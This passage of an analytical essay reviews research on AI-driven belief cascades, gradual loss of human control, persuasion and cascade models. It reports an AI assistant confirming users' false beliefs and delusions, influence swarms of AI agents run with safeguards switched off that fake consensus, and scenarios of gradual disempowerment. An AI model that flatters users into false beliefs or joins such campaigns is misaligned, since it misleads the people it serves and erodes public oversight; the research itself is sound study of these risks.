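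A second model adds the conversations that Qiu and colleagues leave out. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026), AI systems put errors into a social network, people pass them around, and the companies then train on the result. Two quantities change from round to round: e, the average error in what people believe, and q, the error in what the AI produces. For the average person, the equations are:

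e(next) = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × e + μ × (1 − κ) × q]

q(next) = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

The other letters are fixed numbers:

- α is how much the network amplifies an error as people repeat it. Above 1, errors grow in the retelling.
- δ is the share of error that people remove by checking or forgetting.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- κ is the share of AI error that a regulator filters out before it reaches anyone.
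- γ is the weight of older data in each round of training, and the rest comes from what people now say.

In the first equation, people's errors next round come partly from one another and partly from AI, and checking shrinks both. In the second, the AI's errors drift towards those of the people it learns from. Small errors die out over time if

(1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

and grow if the left-hand side is above 1. The training weight γ drops out of this condition, so faster retraining on social data can change how quickly errors grow or fade but not which of the two happens. Solving for κ gives the minimum filtering:

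κ* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)] / [(1 − δ)μ]

Suppose that errors grow by half in each retelling (α = 1.5) and that checking removes a fifth of them (δ = 0.2). The requirement then depends on AI's share of information as follows:

| AI's share of information (μ) | Left-hand side without filtering | Minimum filtering of AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | Even complete filtering fails |
| 20% | 1.12 | 75% |
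| 30% | 1.08 | 33% |
| 40% | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |

Bos and Bosi's equations imply that the need for filtering falls as AI's share rises, which is the opposite of what they conclude. They say the requirement increases with AI's share wherever the network would be stable without AI, but in that range their formula gives a number below zero, which means the network needs no filtering. People amplify one another's errors by α, while errors from AI arrive without that first boost, so replacing human gossip with AI answers makes the network more stable. In this model, AI therefore can't destabilise a society whose errors would otherwise die out.

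A later part of the paper makes a better argument, in which people decide how much effort to put into checking. They check less when AI supplies more of their information or makes more errors. Take a network with α = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, in which AI supplies 30% of information. The left-hand side is 0.86, so errors die out. If reliance on AI reduced δ to 0.05, the left-hand side would rise to about 1.02 and errors would grow. Filtering out about 6% of AI errors would stop this growth, as would a small recovery in checking. On this reading, the decline in checking is a greater danger than the errors in AI answers.

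The equations hold only for small errors, so they can show when errors start to grow, but not whether that growth ends in the "informational collapse" that Bos and Bosi warn about or levels off at a tolerable amount of error. The threshold also blurs the distinction between slow erosion and a sudden cascade. A society could lose the habit of checking over many years with little visible effect, then cross the threshold, after which errors would start to multiply.

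### What people accept from a chatbot

Real conversations give some idea of how often people accept false beliefs from AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false. A case is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

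A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". No human read the conversations. On a test set that people had rated, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. Claude rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300.

Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations in which distortion seemed to have happened, because the user said they had adopted the false belief or acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. These made up 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. They included conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for distortion, so dividing this rate by the rate of severe potential would not give the share of severe cases that took effect.

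For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the same rates would mean 76,000 severe cases and 48,000 cases of actual distortion every day. One troubled user may account for many of these conversations, so the number of people affected may be lower. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

Sharma and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower bound on the rate of actual distortion, since most people who act on a false belief won't go back and tell the chatbot. But the figure could also be too high. A rating model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce the entire figure by itself, and agreement to within one level on a test set doesn't rule that out.

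The content of the beliefs matters more here than the number of people who held them. Typically a user brought a suspicion and Claude endorsed it, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". Many of the beliefs concerned secret surveillance, a special spiritual mission or what a partner was really thinking. Forty-eight thousand people who each believe something different are not a belief cascade, and few of these beliefs would affect who oversees AI.

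In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, users seldom checked Claude's claims against anything else. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without noticing. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses to train Claude and found that it neither clearly rewarded nor clearly discouraged such answers.

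Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion or similar problems, such as leaving moral judgments to Claude, rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This might be an early sign of erosion of control. It might also have happened because different people started leaving ratings, or because users became more willing to discuss personal troubles. The data can't separate these explanations.

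### What AI strips from a text

Even a careful official can check only what reaches her, and AI systems summarise or rewrite more and more text before a person sees it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what survives when AI relays a text repeatedly. They told one copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next copy, and so on through 100 relays. They ran each chain 100 times.

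One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 details marked in advance. On average about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The city's name always survived. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared almost at once. Half of the expressions of doubt were gone after a single relay.

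In another test, ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners, with tones ranging from extreme caution to absolute certainty. After 100 relays, they all sounded about equally sure, at a moderate level. The range of certainty had shrunk by 87.5%, so readers could hardly tell tentative claims from well-established ones. The relays usefully toned down overstatement, but they also made tentative claims sound firmer.

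Disagreement was also lost. An article on data privacy began with three points of view, and on average fewer than one remained. At first, all the copies acknowledged that every option had costs, but only 59% still did at the end. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put strong and weak political arguments into the same text, the competition reduced the survival of the weak ones much more. Arguments for and against each policy survived about equally well, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about a hidden political slant. But the weak arguments were valid, and were weak only in the sense that they were less likely to occur to people.

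People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. This is a problem for anyone who oversees AI. Suppose an inspector reports that a system will "probably" fail under certain conditions, gives a percentage, and notes that a colleague disagrees. A minister who reads an AI summary of an AI summary of that report may learn little more than which system was inspected, and may trust the summary more because it reads smoothly.

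The experiment probably overstates the everyday problem. An instruction to pass on the important parts makes the model more likely to drop the rest, few documents go through 100 relays, and other models may behave differently. The minister can also ask for the original report. The loss becomes hard to undo only if officials stop asking for the originals, or if AI systems write those too and nobody records the doubts.

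## The case that persuasion is hard and societies push back

A belief cascade requires many people to change their minds quickly, and a gradual loss of control requires them to put up with it for years. Sceptics doubt that people would do either. They think that most AI content goes unread, that its readers are harder to fool than alarmed commentators assume, and that people who are losing jobs and influence will fight back.

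### Scarce attention

The number of minds a message changes is the number of people who see it multiplied by the share of them it persuades. Most experiments measure only the second factor, because researchers show the message to every participant. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that audience size usually matters more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

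An operator would gain far more from a bigger audience than from more persuasive writing, and AI mainly helps with the writing. Suppose an ordinary post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or ten people. A post three times as persuasive would win over 30, while an ordinary post that reached 100,000 people would win over 1,000. Posting more doesn't solve this, because if AI multiplied the number of posts by ten and people spent no more time reading, the average post would have a tenth as many readers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* describes people's attention as the main bottleneck for AI misinformation.

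Researchers who think AI is very persuasive accept much of this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat human experts who had prepared and had incentives to win. But the paper also says that quantity may matter more than quality in the real world, and that platforms control who can reach their users and will probably tighten these controls as AI improves.

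Some influence operators already pay to reach people. In 2022, researchers described pro-Western influence campaigns linked to the Pentagon, after Twitter and Meta had removed well over 100 of the accounts involved. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) reports that later Pentagon campaigns bought ads and reached millions of people. Some of those people responded with Community Notes, X's user-written corrections, or asked the chatbot Grok about the ads.

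*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. It expects lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to produce at scale. It makes an exception for governments that control how AI is developed, since they could build their preferred narratives into the technology. Users of that AI would then receive the same state-backed signal.

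Their exception points to a gap in the argument. A chatbot does not have to compete for attention, because its user has come with a question. When Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, they were answering people who might never have seen the video. Some operators now seem to write for machines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 unsigned reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Such a scheme hardly needs human readers, although this case is evidence only of an attempt.

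Scarce attention also fits the first view, which expects most campaigns to fail. Swarms would also try to increase their reach directly, by liking and sharing one another's posts until a platform's algorithm showed those posts to more people.

An online campaign may need only a small audience if that audience includes influential people. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. That limits how many people a campaign can reach directly. But those online include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. A false story could spread from them to radio talk shows, while the correction stayed online.

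### How gullible people are

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. They compare a new claim with what they already believe, and consider who is making it and why. He thinks many false beliefs survive because holding them does the believer no harm. Large numbers of Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, but hardly any of them acted on it. This is less reassuring about elections, because people can also vote on a false belief with little consequence to themselves.

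Older research also found that most people saw very little false news. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 1% of the users studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. On average, a user in that 1% saw about 400 times as much of it as a user outside it. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such work and concluded that false and inflammatory content mostly reaches a small fringe strongly motivated to look for it.

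Simon, Altay and Mercier applied this reasoning to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They concluded that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal were overblown. People who want false stories already have more than they can read, so producing more of them would attract few new readers.

Later experiments also suggest that personalising messages does little to make them more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) used GPT-4 to try to change people's minds about immigration and schooling. Some participants read a generic message, while others read a message tailored to them or had a conversation with the AI. Neither tailoring nor conversation worked better than the generic message (PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, 2026). This weakens the case that AI swarms would gain influence by writing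 separate appeals for each community, though they could still gain it by faking agreement, which the experiment did not test.

The 2023 case has held up worst on persuasiveness. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that gains in persuasiveness shrank as models got larger. This suggested a limit only for single messages, and AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans in conversation. Single messages can also have sizeable effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to *Slapping an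 AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). Labels naming AI as the author made no difference to this effect, even though most participants believed them.

People probably have weaker opinions about paying athletes than about abortion, so they may be easier to persuade about paying athletes. Many questions about AI oversight are more like that one, since few voters have a settled view on who should inspect a data centre or how long a company should test a model before release. Mercier's defence is weakest on such questions, because people have few existing beliefs to compare a new claim with.

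The findings about concentrated exposure may not carry over to AI answers either. They describe people who encountered false stories through the accounts they followed and the sites they visited. Someone who asks a search engine an ordinary question now gets an AI summary whether or not they belong to a fringe group. If that summary is wrong, the number of people who see the error depends on how many ask, and most of them are no longer in the most trusting 1%.

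### What real campaigns have achieved

*Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reviewed well-documented influence campaigns that used AI. The campaigns were producing more content, and producing it faster, but the content was poor and attracted little genuine engagement. CopyCop, a Russia-linked campaign, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. A Chinese network that disguised material from state television failed to remove the broadcaster's logo from some of its images.

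Better models will remove the clumsy mistakes in AI propaganda, so those mistakes are a poor reason for long-term confidence. They may not have been the main obstacle anyway. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes research on a Russian-backed site that published much more after it adopted AI, while readers found its articles as credible and persuasive as before. If well-written articles were enough to change beliefs widely, a site like that should have had a large effect.

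The number of foreign influence campaigns has not settled down as some expected. In a talk in October 2025, summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro said that only China and Russia were still launching new operations, and that there was little evidence of major effects. Within a year, new Iranian and Israeli operations had appeared. A New York Times report from September 2026, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes operators who built AI agents from freely available Chinese models and in most cases switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated their messages with little human help.

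The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary people in American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, ran thousands of accounts that joined discussions of the Israeli election, some supporting Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. Officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

A month later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Daniel Schroeder, who also led the paper warning about swarms, wrote it with Gerald Walulya and 13 others, so sceptics can cite it without relying on a fellow sceptic. The paper predicts that mixed teams will come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement and AI providing volume and translation. Its finding is consistent with the Times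 report if "fully autonomous" excludes agents that people set up and direct, but such agents are already close to full autonomy. Neither source gives evidence that the agents changed many minds.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) takes a similar position on the wider field. Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet used it to produce articles. AI can increase the quantity and quality of such work, but DiResta considers its influence on public opinion an open question.

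Large view counts don't establish that people were persuaded. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, narratives from Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views, according to CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, but only about 126,000 engagements, such as likes and replies. That is about one engagement for every 1,800 views. Most viewers may have scrolled past, and some may have been bots.

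Propaganda might work without persuading anyone, however. In Jackson and Hendrix's interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain how they measured the extent to which invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, took over the conversation about him on X. Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group behind the Talarico video, invented the stories and used influencers to spread them. In one, Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could count posts containing both words and attribute nearly all of them to the story.

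In the week after each of 11 such stories appeared between 2023 and 2025, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy were about the story. Linvill thinks getting people to talk about a story is often the aim, because a politician who sees everyone discussing a scandal may assume that voters believe it. The figure includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories, and the researchers chose well-documented stories, which had probably spread further than most. The campaign also relied on influencers who already had followers, which fits the sceptics' point about attention. But the result weakens any argument that a campaign did no harm simply because it changed few people's minds.

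Believers in either danger can also reply that researchers would miss many effects. X has largely withdrawn from the arrangements companies used to share information about influence networks. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recounts that Stanford researchers found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. Small effects are hard to detect even with good data. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 9,800 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, and 980,000 in each for a shift of a tenth of a point. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing whether repeated doses of partisan media add up would take an unrealistic number of respondents.

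This reply supports the second view more than the first. A slow drift of a tenth of a point a month could go undetected in every study and still add up to 12 points in ten years. Poor measurement could also hide the early stages of a sudden cascade that shifted opinion by 20 points across a whole country, but the full shift would show up in ordinary opinion polls, even if nobody could say what caused it.

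### Whether people would resist

Even if AI could move beliefs or take over decisions, people might notice and object. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual loss of control leave this out and portray society as passive. He mainly criticises Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe and the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues. Both rely on feedback, but he says they include only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as officials who rely on AI losing skills and then relying on it more. Feedback could also slow adoption, for example if job losses led to protests and then to new rules.

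Jedlička thinks history makes it unlikely that people would lose control to AI without resisting. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' demand for protective rules in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, a tendency psychologists call reactance. An assistant that seemed to run its user's life could provoke this response.

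A gradual loss of human control that had to succeed in the European Union, the United States and China would meet different obstacles in each. The EU has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the US, and the Chinese state controls both companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore expects some countries to restrict AI and others to become dependent on it, whereas gradual scenarios assume that it spreads fairly uniformly.

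He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", in which people would act on the expectation of very powerful AI before it existed, strongly enough to change whether or how anyone built it. A bank run is similar, because even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of losing control to AI could have the opposite effect, if it led people to stop the development that would have caused the loss.

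Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades, and that people who depend on AI companies for their living might form a bloc to defend them. He also warns of survivorship bias, since the societies that can look back on earlier technological traps and feel reassured are the ones that escaped them. His paper identifies ways a gradual loss of control could stop or reverse, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

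Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, but they think AI-run security forces could contain it. Their theory also gives a reason why ordinary protest might fail. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, as Hollywood studios needed writers in 2023. If automation reduced workers' bargaining power by 10% a year, a movement that took ten years to organise would have about 35% of that power left when it was ready.

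The sceptics' arguments are also in tension with each other. If public opinion is very hard to move, a mass movement to restrain AI should be hard to start. Both arguments could be right if people ignore propaganda but respond to what happens to them, such as losing a job. American opposition to data centres fits this pattern, since people are worried about electricity prices and water use. DiResta says that Chinese accounts are exploiting the opposition but did not create it.

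That explanation works best when the harm is obvious, but it would not be obvious if people grew richer as they lost influence. They would then have to act on a forecast, as in Jedlička's social singularity, and the sceptics think it would be hard to persuade them to accept one. Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Whether the unrest restored human control would depend on how much people could still disrupt by refusing to work, pay taxes or obey.

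## Whether AI makes very large cascades more likely

Sceptics and their opponents largely agree that most AI content changes few minds. They disagree about the exceptions, so it matters whether AI raises the odds of a cascade that spreads through a whole society. The simplest model for estimating those odds is a branching process. One person shares a claim, a few of the people who see it adopt it and share it too, and the chain continues until nobody new joins. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each adopter leads to adopt the claim.

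### Why a small rise in R matters

When R is below 1, every chain dies out. The first person passes the claim to R people on average, those people pass it to R² more, and so on, so the average cascade size is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

The largest cascades are much more sensitive to R than the average is. Suppose the number of people each adopter wins over varies by pure chance around R, in the pattern statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The Borel distribution then gives the probability that a cascade stops at exactly n people:

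e^(−Rn) × (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

Adding this up for every n above 1,000 gives the last column below.

| R | Average size | Chance that nobody passes the claim on | Chance of passing 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 1 in 60 |

Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times as large, but a cascade of more than 1,000 people about 1,700 times as likely. The share of claims that never spread hardly changes, so someone who watched only ordinary posts would notice very little.

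A cascade across a whole society needs an even higher R. At R = 0.99, a chain has practically no chance of reaching a million people, and at R = 0.999 the chance is about 1 in 6,000. Once R exceeds 1, some chains stop only when they run short of people who haven't heard the claim. At R = 1.1, about 18% of chains do this.

*Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of model with real chains of retweets and found a good fit. R was about 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for links posted in October 2010. The second figure is probably too high for ordinary links, because the sample favoured links that had spread widely.

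Most sharers prompted no retweets and a few prompted a great many, a much more uneven distribution than chance would produce. Such unevenness makes large cascades more likely. If R stays at 0.9 but the variance in how many people each adopter wins over is ten times as great, the chance of passing 1,000 people rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 650. One sharer with a huge following can therefore make a large difference. In the Talarico case, the account with 185,000 followers may well have done more to spread the fake video than the fifteen bots that shared it first.

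### More posts, higher R and links between communities

AI could help cascades grow by supplying more starting points, by raising R, or by linking communities that rarely hear from one another.

If R stays the same, the number of large cascades grows in proportion to the number of claims, so ten times as many claims will produce ten times as many cascades of more than 1,000 people. Raising R from 0.90 to 0.92 would have the same effect with no increase in the number of claims.

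An operator could raise R by having AI write posts that people are more inclined to pass on, or by testing many versions of a claim and keeping the most successful. If this raised R by just 5%, from 0.9 to 0.945, the chance that a claim reaches more than 1,000 people would rise about a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. Few experiments could detect a 5% difference in sharing. Experiments on AI persuasion don't show whether AI has this effect either, because they measure changes of opinion, and people share many things they don't believe.

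Links between communities can determine whether a craze stays local or becomes national. In a hypothetical country of many separate communities, each with 1,000 people and an R of 1.5, a claim that takes off in one community reaches about 583 people before it runs short of new people to reach. When somebody carries it to a fresh community, it takes off there about 58% of the time. To keep spreading, it must therefore pass from each community where it takes off to about 1.7 others, which requires about one in 340 adopters to carry it across. If only one in 500 does, the claim dies out after a few communities, but if one in 200 does, it can cross the country.

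AI translation and rewriting could raise that fraction, since a claim in one group's slang or language may mean little to the next group. A swarm could also skip this step by posting in every community itself. But these advantages depend on people having time to read the posts.

### Limited attention as a brake

People who receive more posts pass on a smaller share of them. Gleeson and colleagues compared two models of retweeting. In the first, all users are equally likely to retweet a post they receive. In the second, which represents limited attention, a user's chance of retweeting a post is inversely proportional to the number of accounts she follows, so someone who follows 1,000 accounts is a tenth as likely to retweet a given post as someone who follows 100. The second model matched the data better.

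Sreenivasan (2015), in *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention*, found in simulations that content could go viral only if users' attention span was above a certain minimum. Above that minimum, users with shorter attention spans had to forward messages more readily for anything to go viral. An AI assistant that read a long feed and picked out the popular items might make it easier for content to go viral by extending its user's attention.

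*Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* describes a model that can be used to calculate how a flood of new posts affects R. Each user has a screen that holds only the latest post she received. At each step, a random user either writes a new post, with probability μ, or reshares the post on her screen. That post then replaces whatever was on her followers' screens. If one post in ten is new (μ = 0.1), each new post gets nine reshares on average, so the average cascade contains ten posts and R is 0.9. In general, R averages 1 − μ.

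If AI doubles the number of new posts while people reshare no more than before, there are two new posts for every nine reshares, and R falls from 0.9 to about 0.82. The chance that any one post reaches more than 1,000 people drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200 billion. In this model, very large cascades therefore become rarer, even though there are twice as many posts.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, the model treats all posts as equally attractive, but an exceptional claim could have an R above 1 on a platform where the average was 0.82. Second, AI-run accounts aren't constrained by limited attention, so they can reshare a post as much as their operator likes, which puts it in front of real people.

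Limited attention doesn't rule out large cascades among people either, though it stops the average post from spreading without limit. *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013) reports that when new posts are very rare, competition between them holds R almost exactly at 1, and a few posts become far more popular than the rest although none is better than another. *The effects of network structure, competition and memory time* (2015) derives the same value for a related model. At R = 1, about one post in 40 reaches more than 1,000 people.

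### Beliefs that need several apparent sources

In a branching process, each exposure to a claim has an independent chance of persuading someone. This may suit gossip, but people often want to see several others adopt a belief before they do. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls the first pattern simple contagion and uses the term complex contagion for cases where adoption requires a critical number of exposures.

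*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each person a threshold, the fraction of their contacts who must adopt before they do. If everyone's threshold is 18%, one adopter is enough to sway someone with five contacts, because one in five is 20%, but not someone with six, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls people vulnerable if a single adopter can sway them, which in this example means people with five contacts or fewer. A small start can grow into a very large cascade only if enough vulnerable people are in contact with one another to form a cluster that runs through the whole network.

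The cluster has its own version of R, the average number of other vulnerable people each vulnerable person leads to. In a random network where people average four contacts, it is about 1.7, which is above 1, so the cluster exists. It falls to about 0.9 at an average of six contacts and about 0.3 at eight, because hardly anyone has few enough contacts for a single adopter to sway them. Below an average of about one contact, the network breaks into separate pieces and nothing can spread far.

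Networks are most dangerous when people have almost too many contacts for a cascade to spread. Most new beliefs die out at once because one adopter isn't enough to sway the first adopter's contacts. Very occasionally, a belief reaches the vulnerable cluster, a connected group of people whom one adopter can sway. As they adopt it, other people come to have two or three contacts who hold the belief, which is enough to sway them too, and it spreads through nearly the whole network. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 people near this limit, with about six contacts each. In 1,000 trials, one cascade took over the whole network and the rest stayed small. He describes such systems as "robust yet fragile". A society could resist hundreds of false stories and still be taken over by the next one, so a record of resisting them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

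The model also implies that AI could either help or hinder the spread of a belief by linking more people together. Extra links help spread a claim that people accept after one exposure. But they can block a belief that people adopt only when a fixed fraction of their contacts hold it, because each adopter then makes up a smaller share of those contacts. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy made a related point in 2007. An acquaintance in a distant town can pass on news of a job vacancy, but a belief that people adopt only after hearing it from three sources will not spread through that acquaintance alone.

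Coordinated accounts can get around this obstacle by posting the same claim together. Suppose a woman has 20 friends, each with an independent 1% chance of posting a claim, and she will believe it only if three apparent sources post it. The chance that at least three friends post it is about 0.1%. If two fake accounts in her feed also post it, one real friend is enough, and the chance rises to about 18%. The fake accounts don't have to be persuasive, as long as she thinks they are real people.

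Once fake accounts have convinced one user, the operator can't leave the claim to spread by itself, because her friends also need to see it from three sources and her post is only one. The fake accounts have to appear in her friends' feeds too, at least until there are enough real believers to take over. This is expensive for human operators but suits an AI swarm. Starting in many places at once also helps. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* notes that in Watts's model a sufficiently large number of initial adopters produces a large cascade whatever the threshold.

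How people decide whether to accept a claim can matter more than how many accounts push it. *Cognitive cascades* tests several acceptance rules in simulations of a random network of 500 people with about 25 contacts each. A belief soon took over the whole network under simple contagion, but nobody's belief changed under a threshold rule. Under another rule, people accepted only messages fairly close to what they already believed. An unchanging message then moved mostly people who were already near it, and switching the message abruptly moved nobody further. Only a message that shifted in small steps brought everyone to the opposite end of the scale.

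A swarm that adjusts its message as people react could attempt such a gradual shift over months. But all of these results depend on rules that the researchers chose, and real beliefs may follow different rules depending on the subject. People might believe a rumour about an AI company after hearing it once, but begin to doubt a regulator's honesty only after hearing many such claims.

### When everyone consults the same AI

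A chatbot answer, or an AI label on a news story, can reach millions of people even if nobody passes it on, so a low R doesn't limit its reach. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI signal of this kind to the 1992 cascade model. In this version, people judge in turn whether a news story is true, and all see the same AI verdict. Each person's own impression is right with probability q.

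If people think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impression, the first person follows it even when her own impression disagrees, and a cascade starts at once. Everyone follows the AI, so the crowd is only as accurate as the AI, however many people take part.

If people think the AI is less accurate than they are, the first person goes by her own impression. If she agrees with the AI, their combined judgment outweighs any later person's impression, and everyone follows it. If she disagrees, the second person also goes by his own impression. If he disagrees with the AI too, the two human judgments outweigh the AI's and start a cascade in the other direction. If he agrees with it, his judgment cancels hers and a new round begins with the next person. One person who agrees with the AI at the start of a round is therefore enough to start a cascade toward its verdict, while a cascade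 against it takes two people in a row who disagree.

When the AI is right, the crowd ends up right with probability

q / (1 − q + q²)

and when the AI is wrong, with probability

q² / (1 − q + q²).

At q = 0.7, that is 89% when the AI is right and 62% when it is wrong. As long as people regard the AI as weaker than themselves, its actual accuracy affects how often each case arises but doesn't change either figure.

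Trusting an AI more can make a crowd less accurate. Suppose the AI and each person are right 70% of the time. If people treat the AI as slightly less accurate than themselves, the crowd is right about 81% of the time. If they treat it as equally accurate, everyone copies it and the crowd is right 70% of the time. Lu and colleagues calculate that, when people are right 70% of the time, the AI must be right about 84.5% of the time before copying it gives better results than treating it as weak evidence.

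The resulting agreement also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten people in a row endorse the verdict of an AI that is right 85% of the time. An observer who took them for ten independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would put the odds in favour of the verdict at about 4,800 to 1. If all ten copied the AI, the real odds are less than 6 to 1.

A shared signal matters most for tail events because it makes separate groups go wrong together. Imagine 100 towns that each judge a story without hearing from the others. In the 1992 model with q = 0.7, about a quarter of the towns reach the wrong answer, but all 100 would practically never be wrong at once. If every town instead copies one AI that is right 85% of the time, each town is wrong only 15% of the time, but all 100 are wrong together. Even without a swarm or propaganda, AI could therefore improve people's judgment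 on average and still make the largest shared errors much more likely.

Real towns shared newspapers and television long before AI, so the change is smaller than this comparison suggests. People also use several AI systems, and these don't make all the same mistakes.

People also copy AI less readily than the model's perfectly rational participants would. Lu and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged a total of 40 news stories. A third of the sequences had no AI verdict. In another third, people saw the verdict before forming an impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions only about 51.5%, so a perfectly rational participant who knew both figures would always have followed the AI.

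All 11 people matched the AI in only 4% of sequences when they saw its verdict first, and in 12% when they saw it after forming an impression. On average, they gave the verdict about half as much weight as their own impression. But they gave it as much weight as about six earlier participants' judgments when they saw it first, and three or four when they saw it later.

Most people discounted the AI, but it still changed what the groups concluded, and a mistaken AI left them worse off than having none. Without AI, the majority was right about 54% of the time. With it, the majority was right in 71% of sequences when the AI was right, but in 33% to 38% when the AI was wrong.

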